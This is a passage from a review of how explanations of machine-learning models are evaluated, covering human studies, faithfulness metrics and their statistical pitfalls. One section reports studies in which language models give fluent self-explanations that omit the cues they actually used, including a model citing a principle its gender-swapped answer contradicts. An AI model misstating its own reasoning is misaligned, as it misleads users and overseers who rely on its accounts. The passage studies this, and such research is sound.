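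Nguyen and colleagues tested the automated metrics by correlating heatmap scores with people's accuracy on each image. They scored GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmaps with the pointing game, intersection over union (IoU), and a pass-or-fail version of IoU. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. In the other cases, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap barely overlapped the object.

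However, the correlations cover only the 150 unaltered photographs per collection that the classifier labelled correctly, so the right answer was always "yes". A heatmap that led people to accept every label would have had a perfect human score. The correlations therefore show whether well-placed heatmaps are associated with people accepting correct labels, but not whether they help people catch mistakes.

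### Faithfulness and people's ability to predict the model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a simulation task with 1,150 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Participants studied photographs and the model's outputs, with or without heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for new photographs shown without heatmaps. They did this in three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. Each condition had its own participants, about 30 per scenario after screening, which avoided the practice effects possible in Hase and Bansal's experiment. One control group saw heatmaps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the model.

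Their Utility score divides the accuracy of people who trained with explanations by the accuracy of people who trained without them. If *f*(*x*) is the model's output for image *x*, *ψ*⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*) is the prediction of a person who has trained on *K* images with explanations, and *ψ*⁽⁰⁾(*x*) is the prediction of a person who has trained on the same images without explanations, then

Utility-*K* = *P*( *ψ*⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*) ) / *P*( *ψ*⁽⁰⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*) )

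The overall Utility combines the values from the three rounds. In one test, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who had trained with GradCAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the model's outputs in the three rounds, while people who had trained without heatmaps predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. Dividing the first group's scores by the second's gives 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average 1.34. A value of 1 would mean that the heatmaps made no difference.

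In the second scenario, a model classified leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. In the third, a model classified foxes as kit foxes or red foxes, and the researchers chose the images so that the model misclassified half of them. The methods included occlusion, which covers one patch of an image at a time and records how the model's score changes.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
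|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with leaves, and no method helped with foxes.

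Colin and colleagues then compared Utility with the deletion score. Deletion scores did not explain why heatmaps failed in the fox scenario. In the two scenarios where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The researchers describe the relationship between faithfulness and usefulness as weak and possibly negative.

Another automated measure, which did better, used a program that approximates human judgements of visual similarity to compare the regions a method highlighted in the two classes. The more alike these regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped. A likely reason is that a heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, a participant still doesn't know which ear shape goes with which label.

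This measure may be more useful for choosing a type of explanation than for choosing a heatmap method. Every method had high similarity and low Utility with foxes, so part of the correlation comes from differences between the scenarios. A developer could use the measure as a warning that heatmaps won't help with a task, but it is less useful for choosing between GradCAM and SmoothGrad when heatmaps do help.

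The human results also varied between tasks. GradCAM was clearly the most useful method for huskies and wolves but only average for leaves, while the plain gradient tied for last on the first task and for first on the second. Across the six methods, the correlation between Utility in the two tasks was only about 0.18. A metric that ranks the methods the same way in every task therefore could not match people's results in both.

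### Guided backpropagation wins on the metrics

People did best with guided backpropagation in Biessmann and Refiano's experiment, where no method clearly scored best on the automated metric. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found something close to the opposite. They showed 166 graduates in information and communication technology heatmaps from GradCAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, with one method per group. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with heatmaps and estimated what percentage of that class's images a ResNet-50 network classified correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

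Estimates from the GradCAM group were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. GradCAM's advantage over both was statistically significant but small. In all three groups, participants got 37% to 40% of their judgements about individual photographs wrong, which is not much better than guessing. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction.

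Guided backpropagation had the best average on four of the seven automated metrics, including deletion and a localisation score. Its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.069, compared with about 0.127 for GradCAM and 0.128 for LIME. Kares and colleagues suggest guided backpropagation may be the better choice for audits and other uses where faithfulness matters most. That advice is hard to reconcile with the method's poor results in Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks.

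The two experiments' results for guided backpropagation probably differ because participants did different tasks. Clean outlines help people recognise an expression from a few pixels, but give little information about how often a classifier is right. Presentation may also have favoured GradCAM. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, whereas LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation had none. All participants could see the original photograph above the heatmap, but only the GradCAM group could see directly which part of the object the heatmap marked.

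Kares and colleagues also tested, within each group, whether people's estimates were better for classes whose heatmaps had better scores. Better deletion scores went with better estimates in the guided backpropagation and LIME groups, as did better localisation scores in the GradCAM and guided backpropagation groups. Of the 21 tests, five were significant in the expected direction and seven in the opposite direction.

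All twelve of these results are less secure than their statistical significance suggests. Each metric had only 12 values per group, one for each class, although dozens of people gave answers about each class. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. If the classifier's accuracy was easy to estimate for two or three classes, any metric with unusual values for those classes could appear to predict better or worse performance by participants.

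### Changed examples and fraud reviews

The same question arises for explanations that are not heatmaps. A counterfactual explanation changes the input until the model gives a different answer. For example, it might tell a user that the model would have classified a mushroom as edible if it had been odourless instead of smelling of fish. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven metrics for such explanations with human ratings. Three of the seven are:

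- Sparsity is the number of features that differ between the original input *x* and the changed input *x*′. A lower number means fewer changes.
- Proximity is the total size of the changes, Σ |*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*|. Lower values mean that the changed example stays closer to the original.
- The trust score is the distance from the changed example to the nearest other class, divided by its distance to the class the model now assigns. Each distance is an average over the three nearest training examples. If the distances are 6 and 2, the score is 3, so the changed example lies well within its new class.

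The researchers selected 85 explanations for models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a combined score. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined score, at 0.31. The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1.

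The 0.31 is a weak relationship in either direction, but it is unclear whether explanations with higher trust scores got better or worse ratings. The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it. If they did not reverse it, higher trust scores went with worse ratings. But they interpret their other results as if a higher number means a better rating.

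Some correlations were also much stronger within individual datasets than in the combined data. Sparsity, proximity and several other metrics had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with some of the ratings for mushrooms. For obesity levels, some metrics had correlations between 0.37 and 0.52. Diversity, which measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another, had negative correlations for mushrooms and positive ones for obesity levels. Opposite relationships like these cancel out when the datasets are combined. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

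They also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven metrics, using five types of statistical model. The best type, random forests, had an average *R*² of −0.47, and linear regression had −1.25. A value below zero means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average rating. But each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, and cross-validation left about 20 to 24 of them for fitting models with up to seven metrics. Models fitted to so little data often predict badly even when a relationship exists, so these results don't show that the same metrics would be useless with several hundred explanations.

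Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that, within one dataset, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.5. They argue that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use anyway. This is reasonable for a metric meant to replace a human study, but they could still have missed correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. Their use of ratings is another limitation, because ratings need not match performance. A metric could correlate poorly with ratings and still track usefulness, or the reverse.

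*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting closer to professional practice. Its 37 participants included professional fraud analysts, who reviewed cases with a model's risk score and a bar chart of Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Features not yet added need stand-in values, much as hidden pixels need a fill in a perturbation test. The study compared eight versions of Shapley values that choose these stand-ins differently, for example by using zeros or drawing values from other cases.

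Over 3,735 case reviews, none of the explanations made participants' decisions more accurate, but they consistently made participants more confident. Standard metrics such as sparsity and faithfulness poorly predicted how clear participants found an explanation or how confident they felt. The study gives little information about whether the metrics could predict accuracy, because there were no improvements in accuracy to predict.

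### When researchers change the accuracy of the explanation on purpose

Two popular heatmap methods may have similar metric scores but look very different, so comparing them shows little about the effect of faithfulness itself. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by controlling how accurate the explanations were. They drew curves with random ups and downs and added a peak or a valley at a random place. The class depended on which one they added. A heatmap marked where the added feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Without the heatmap, the feature was hard to distinguish from the other ups and downs.

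The researchers assigned 200 participants to four groups, whose heatmaps overlapped with the part of the curve that determined the answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the answers of a supposed AI on 20 new curves. There was no real model, so the researchers knew the correct explanation.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Outputs predicted correctly |
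|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Participants were clearly less accurate at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed close to chance while others did very well.

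The accuracy of an explanation can matter to people, at least when they have no other way to find the evidence. Baer and colleagues also cite three earlier experiments, on birds, architectural styles and logic puzzles, in which deliberately wrong explanations led to worse decisions. By contrast, the lay users who checked ImageNet labels could often recognise the object themselves and ignore a bad heatmap.

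The result does not validate the deletion score, however, because people may respond to faithfulness even if deletion measures it badly. The researchers could measure overlap with the decisive region exactly because they had placed the region themselves. For a real network, a perturbation test can only estimate faithfulness, and the estimate depends on choices such as the fill. Ratings were not a reliable substitute either, since they correlated with participants' accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps.

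### Why a weak correlation can mislead

The studies differ in what they correlate and in how much human data lies behind each point.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Human measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 150 images per collection, within one heatmap method | Accepting a correct label |
| Colin and colleagues | Six heatmap methods in each of three scenarios | Predicting the model's output |
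| Kares and colleagues | Three heatmap methods, and 12 image classes within each | Estimating the model's accuracy |
| Liedeker and colleagues | 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, all from one method | Ratings |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | Individual case reviews with eight versions of one method | Clarity and confidence |

The coefficients of Nguyen and colleagues measure whether people did better on the images for which GradCAM's heatmap had a better score. How well people do depends heavily on the image, since almost everyone will accept the label "zebra" for a clear photograph of a zebra, wherever the heatmap points. The coefficients don't show whether the method with the better average score helps people more on average, which is what someone choosing between GradCAM and LIME needs to know.

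Results for single items and for whole methods can therefore conflict. In the study by Kares and colleagues, people shown guided backpropagation tended to make better estimates for classes with better deletion scores. But guided backpropagation had by far the best average deletion score of the three methods, and people did better with GradCAM. A developer who had seen only the first result might have chosen a method by its deletion score and picked the wrong one for this task.

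Averages can also make the same relationship look much closer than individual results do, because averaging removes most of the differences between people. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the correlation between overlap and the average accuracy of the four groups is about 0.98. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.35 between overlap and the individual scores of the 200 participants.

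Comparing whole methods has its own drawback because there are usually few of them. With six methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with three it has to exceed 0.997. Colin and colleagues could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.6 within a single scenario.

#### Restricted range

A correlation shrinks when the things being compared are too similar, an effect statisticians call range restriction. In Baer and colleagues' study, overlap correlated with individual accuracy at about 0.35 across all four groups. The correlation would have been about 0.15 with only the 100% and 85% groups, and about 0.07 with only the 70% and 55% groups. A researcher who had tested either pair alone might have concluded that the explanation's accuracy hardly matters.

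If the relationship follows a straight line, the effect is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the correlation over the full range and *u* the fraction of the metric's original spread (its standard deviation) that remains. The correlation in the narrower sample is

*r*′ = *r u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.6 and half the spread, this gives 0.3/√0.73, or about 0.35.

Researchers often test a narrow range of explanations without intending to, because they prefer methods that already seem good. Nguyen and colleagues tried the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study and dropped them because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. This was sensible for a study of how much heatmaps help, but it removed the explanations most likely to do badly in tests with people. Liedeker and colleagues generated all their counterfactuals with a single method, and the combined ratings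 had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale.

#### Noisy human data

Unreliable measures also limit how high a correlation can be, as in Biessmann and Refiano's experiment. The general formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human measure)

If the true correlation is 0.6, the metric has no random error, and the human measure has a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.25, or 0.3.

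A reliability of 0.25 is plausible for the image-level data of Nguyen and colleagues. In their ImageNet experiment, 161 participants completed 30 scored trials each, spread over five conditions and 450 images. That is about two answers per image in each condition, so most images could only score 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose the share of people who would accept the label averages 80% across images, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The true variance is then 0.15², or 0.0225. With two answers per image, chance adds a variance of (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.0225)/2, or about 0.069, so the reliability is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.069), or about 0.25.

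Under these assumptions, their highest coefficient, 0.22, would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.44. With 150 images, though, the 95% confidence interval for 0.22 runs from about 0.06 to 0.37, which becomes 0.12 to 0.73 after the correction. The localisation score might therefore be anything from a nearly worthless guide to people's decisions on these images to quite a good one.

More answers per image would solve much of this problem. With 20 answers instead of two, the reliability in the same example would rise to about 0.77, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.53. Including more methods, some of them deliberately bad, would widen the range. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at $50, so testing 20 methods would cost about $1,000. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) have already had 24 annotators rate explanations from 20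 methods in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*.

#### What noise cannot explain

Attenuation brings a correlation closer to zero but does not reverse its sign. Chance can reverse the sign when there are few items, which may explain the odd results from the 12 image classes of Kares and colleagues. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the opposite correlations that Liedeker and colleagues found for mushrooms and obesity levels. About six of the 126 coefficients they computed within the datasets would be significant by chance, but for mushrooms the correlations for several metrics were consistent with people preferring fewer and smaller changes, and the coefficients reached −0.64.

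People may want different things from an explanation in different tasks. A single changed feature may be enough to explain why a mushroom counts as poisonous, while a prediction about obesity may call for several changes to diet and exercise. If so, collecting more ratings would make the estimates of both correlations more precise but would not bring them closer together. The experiments of Colin and colleagues suggest that how well an explanation helps people perform also depends on the task, since the heatmap method that best exposed a reliance on snow was not the best for learning to classify leaves.

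## Can tests with people favour explanations that misdescribe the model?

When an automated score and a human result disagree, the human result may be the one that is wrong. If a model relies on something odd or objectionable, people may prefer an explanation that leaves it out, so a method that misdescribes the model could score higher in a human test than one that describes it correctly.

### How human scores can reward persuasion

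Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, a short position paper without experiments, argues that tests with people can favour explanations that misdescribe the model. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows. If the format is a list of rules, the descriptive explanation is the list whose predictions differ least from the model's. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that accuracy to suit the user, usually by being simpler but sometimes by fitting what the user already believes. Some persuasion is unavoidable, and it can be harmless, but it becomes dangerous when nobody tracks how much accuracy is lost.

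Herman thinks tests with people can unintentionally favour explanations that misdescribe the model. If people give higher scores to explanations that match their expectations, and journals publish the highest-scoring methods for other researchers to copy, the methods will drift towards those expectations. This drift is less of a problem for machine translation, which aims to do what people do, than for explanations of a model that may work quite differently from a person. Schmidt and Biessmann cite Herman's dilemma but also report a consensus that good explanations overlap with human intuitions, which is close to the standard Herman warns against.

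Herman proposes two remedies. One is to work in two steps. A developer might first fit a decision tree 40 levels deep to the model and check it by computation, then cut it to ten levels for the reader. Comparing the two trees would show what the reader has lost. The other is to write the user's expectations into the objective, with a term such as

*C* × Σ (*y*ᵤₛₑᵣ − *y*ₑₓₚₗ)²

Here *y*ᵤₛₑᵣ is the output the user expects, *y*ₑₓₚₗ is the output the explanation implies, and *C*, between 0 and 1, is how far the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. If a developer adds this term to the usual squared error against the model, the best compromise for a single case is (*y*ₘₒ𝒹ₑₗ + *C* × *y*ᵤₛₑᵣ) / (1 + *C*). With a model output of 0.9, an expectation of 0.3 and *C* = 0.5, the explanation would imply 0.7. The developer knows that this is off by 0.2, whereas a method tuned by trial and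 error on human ratings could contain the same error without anyone noticing. Herman concedes that expectations are expensive to collect and that any human trait missing from the formula would still bias the result.

### What people can and cannot judge

Jacovi and Goldberg go further than Herman. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness, which would mean that a person's opinion of an explanation is no evidence that it is faithful, even before any drift occurs. They also reject two less obvious kinds of human evidence.

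The first is the correct label, or the evidence people have marked for it, because comparing an explanation with either penalises a faithful account of a mistake. The second is users' performance on a task. Users will make better decisions whenever how sensible an explanation looks is correlated with how often the model is right, as with the imaginary system that highlights punctuation when the model is wrong.

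Earlier results support this worry. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, a heatmap computed without the classifier helped people check ImageNet labels about as much as GradCAM did. In Biessmann and Refiano's study, the method that people did best with fails a check on whether its heatmaps depend on the network's last layer.

However, the argument only rules out judging an explanation by inspection. A person who can't judge an explanation by looking at it can still use it to predict the model's outputs and check whether the predictions are correct.

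### The bail model that law students trusted

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to mislead people with explanations that were almost perfectly accurate by a standard automated measure. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

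The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, which the students wanted left out, and ignored the two facts they wanted included. It predicted with 83% accuracy whether defendants would flee or commit another crime. Because the model was a set of readable rules, the researchers could show it directly to some participants. For the others they built three explanations, also sets of rules, and measured each one's fidelity, the share of the model's predictions it reproduced on new cases. Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment, about ten in each group, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

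| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were so small that the percentages are rough, but a gap between 9% and 88% is far too wide to be chance. The researchers had even warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The participants' written reasons confirmed that they had mostly looked for race and gender.

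This is strong evidence against asking people whether an explanation makes them trust a model. It is equally strong evidence against relying on fidelity, an automated metric that differed by less than one percentage point between the explanation that exposed the bias and the one that hid it best. Because the researchers designed the explanations to mislead, the experiment shows that explanations can mislead people, but not how often those from ordinary methods do.

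### Advice that people accept whether it is right or wrong

Explanations can also cause over-reliance, where people follow a model's output even when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from an American law-school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person (84% on reviews and 65% on logic questions). People could therefore gain little by simply following the AI, unlike in Lai and Tan's study.

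Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without the AI, 89% with its recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the words supporting the recommendation were also highlighted. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 2 percentage points more of the right recommendations and 10 points more of the wrong ones. Team accuracy would hardly change with an AI that is right 84% of the time, but would fall by 4 points with one that is right half the time. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy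 by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

Some of the explanations in this experiment could not have been faithful because they did not come from the model. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote an argument for each possible answer, based partly on a preparation book. For the reviews, one condition used phrases that a researcher had picked as convincing. Participants preferred these hand-picked phrases to explanations computed from the model, although their decisions were not significantly better with them. Choosing between the explanations by their ratings would therefore have favoured those that contained nothing about how the model worked.

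### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can explain its own answer in fluent prose, which makes it harder to tell whether the explanation is faithful or only convincing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach their answers but rarely mentioned them in their written reasoning. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answer with those the model mentions in its explanation, and reports plausible but unfaithful explanations from the models tested.

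Readers often accept such text as accurate. Many participants interviewed for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) treated ChatGPT's responses as somewhat faithful accounts of how it had arrived at its answers. The text can also change what people believe about the question itself. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions and found that a language model's arguments for or against an answer shifted how plausible people found it.

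Few experiments measure both how convincing an explanation is and whether it is faithful. One by Sharma and colleagues comes close. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that users in that experiment who saw a single response trusted it equally whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful.

Palod and colleagues tested persuasion on difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each condition had 25 people, who each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The acceptance rates below for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy and other rates the researchers report.

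| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | about 53% | 53.8% |
| The model's reasoning text | 76.0% | about 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that text | 64.6% | about 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | about 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | about 47% | 60.4% |

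Reasoning text and one-sided arguments both made people accept about 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only 2 to 5 points more of the wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. The researchers' conclusion that both are persuasive but not informative is therefore stronger than their results support. Each condition contained only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and a difference of 5 points could easily be chance. The clearer problem is that the one-sided arguments raised acceptance even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them. V3 could justify R1's answers but had no access to how R1 had produced them.

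People also misjudge which parts of a model's reasoning text influenced later parts. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version had a different meaning, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on it. Eighty graduates then answered 50 questions by picking the influential sentence from four options. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

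One question shows why this was so hard. The model is working out how far James sprints in a week and writes that each sprint is 60 metres. A reader would trace this to the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The distance is also in the original problem, so the model can recover it when the earlier sentence is missing. This is the same problem of redundant evidence that affects perturbation tests on images. The low score exaggerates how badly people misunderstand the reasoning, since a sentence can influence the model without being indispensable. But it shows that readers can't tell which sentences the next step depends on.

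### Scoring people against the model's own outputs

These objections apply most strongly to ratings and to tasks scored against the true answer, where an explanation can succeed without containing anything true about the model. In a simulation task, participants are right only if they predict the model's output. Suppose an explanation attributes a bail model's decisions to missed court dates when the model actually uses gender. Participants who believe it will make the wrong prediction for every woman who has missed a court date, and they will make more mistakes the more convincing they find it.

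Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this kind of test on explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly changed question, and predicts the model's new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

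(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and income, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer. This comparison addresses the worry about persuasion, because another model can write an equally sensible justification. The extra gain suggests that the self-explanations contained information specific to the model that wrote them.

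The test also exposed false explanations. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who relied on the stated principle, which many readers would find respectable, would have predicted the second answer wrongly. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer in this way.

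The observers were other language models, but Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations improved people's predictions too. Hong and Roth told participants to guess what a "robot" would answer rather than give their own answer. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers had changed the question.

A simulation task needs two safeguards. The first is to include enough cases where the model errs, as Hase and Bansal did. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* used language models in place of people and asked them to predict a classifier's labels for film reviews. They solved the problem themselves instead, giving the true label almost every time, whatever explanation they had seen. This was visible only because the classifier was wrong on half of the test cases.

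The second safeguard is to prevent label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the output without explaining it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score that controls for this. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations reveal the output, and observers' accuracy on those cases rises from 70% to 100%, while on the other 20 it stays at 50%. Overall accuracy rises from 66% to 90%, but the explanations have taught observers nothing they can use on other cases. Withholding explanations for the tested cases, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test, removes the most direct kind of leak.

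Explanations can still leak information in subtler ways. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* replaced the names of professions with labels such as "Class 0" to stop the language models from solving the task directly. The best-scoring explanation then only linked each label to its profession and contained no information about how the classifier decided.

### A false explanation that predicts every tested case

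Even with both safeguards, a simulation task can fail to expose a false explanation. In this invented example, adapted from a proof by Lakkaraju and Bastani, a bail model labels every man risky and every woman not risky. Participants are told instead that the model labels people risky if they have missed a court date, and then predict the model's output for four new defendants.

| Defendant | Missed a court date? | Model's output | Prediction from the false rule | What the defendant did |
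|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Yes | Risky | Risky | Fled |
| Man | Yes | Risky | Risky | Returned to court |
| Woman | No | Not risky | Not risky | Returned to court |
| Woman | No | Not risky | Not risky | Fled |

The model is wrong about two of the four defendants, so participants who predicted what the defendants actually did would score only 50%. Participants see no explanations for the individual cases, so the explanations can't leak the model's outputs. Yet the false rule predicts all four outputs, because every man in the test has missed a court date and no woman has. A case with a woman who had missed a court date would show that the rule is false, but the test doesn't include one.

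Real features rarely coincide perfectly, but an explanation that cites the wrong ones can still pass a test with people. The explanation that 88% of participants trusted in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment reproduced 98.2% of the model's predictions. Someone who applied it without error to 20 randomly chosen defendants would have about a 70% chance of correctly predicting the model's output for all 20. Adding more cases where the model misjudged the defendant may not reveal the problem, because the test needs cases where the explanation and the model disagree.

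The obvious remedy is to change one feature at a time, for example by changing only a patient's sex from male to female. But this can produce cases that don't occur in reality. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier method of this kind created medically inconsistent records of breast-cancer patients, so they used only real records that differed in at most two features. Real records keep the test realistic, but they also preserve the correlations that can hide an explanation's errors. Perturbation tests involve much the same choice, because the replacement for the removed part of an input can either look natural or fully remove the evidence.

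A person could correctly predict a model's output on every possible input without knowing how the model computes it. For example, one program can double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating successful prediction as a sign of faithfulness assumes that models with the same outputs reason in the same way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that this assumption is hard to apply to language models, which can answer the same question differently on different runs. The internal computation may not matter to someone checking a bail model for discrimination, as long as the explanation predicts what happens when only the defendant's gender changes, but it matters more to an engineer who wants to repair the model.

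### Which question each test can answer

Ratings can show whether people find an explanation clear or convincing, and tasks scored against the truth can show whether it helps them make correct decisions. A simulation task can show whether it helps them predict what the model will do on cases like those tested. None of these tests, however many people take part, can show whether the model relied on gender. That requires changing the input or the model and observing the effect, which can be done without participants.

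The computation can't show what a judge will understand from the explanation or do with it. That depends on what the judge already knows, how much time they have and what else is on the screen, none of which is a property of the model. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), which uses trained programs to estimate how useful an explanation would be, therefore recommends checking faithfulness separately.

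How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. Jacovi and Goldberg think that perfectly faithful explanations will probably never exist, and they call for ways to judge when one is faithful enough to be useful. An explanation that reproduces 98.2% of a bail model's predictions might be enough for a court that wants to forecast how many defendants the model will flag, but it is worse than no explanation for a lawyer who suspects discrimination.

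## How close to real use must a test of interpretability be?

The case for testing explanations in use rests on three premises:

1. Interpretability is relative to an observer. A chart of feature scores may make a decision clear to an engineer and mean nothing to a judge.
2. The value of interpretability lies in what the observer can then do, such as labelling a face sooner or rejecting a bad recommendation.
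3. What helps an observer depends on the task, on what that person already knows and on how the screen presents the explanation.

If all three claims are true, a measurement of interpretability has to include a person, a task and an interface. Biessmann and Refiano justify their measurements by assuming that a good explanation gives the observer an intuitive understanding, which in turn makes the observer's decisions fast and accurate.

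A critic can reject the claim about value when an explanation is used to audit a model rather than to help a user make a decision. A regulator who asks whether a lender's model relies on postcodes wants a true answer, whether or not it helps loan officers work faster. However, people still read the explanations in many audits. Chen and colleagues imagine a data scientist who worries that a program detects tennis rackets by looking for a person in the picture. To evaluate explanations, they suggest training some models with this fault and some without it, then checking whether data scientists can tell from the explanations which models have it. In that test, people still use the explanations for a task, which is to find a fault in the model.

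The task, user and interface can affect test results to varying degrees. If explanations that helped students with photographs nearly always helped doctors with patients too, researchers could test them on students and generalise. The argument for realistic tests therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that results change with the setting.

### Predicting the AI or deciding with its help

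Some of that evidence comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which gave the same explanations to people doing two different tasks. Crowd workers looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong about six of them. The explanation was a set of four similar plates for half of the photographs and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised for the rest.

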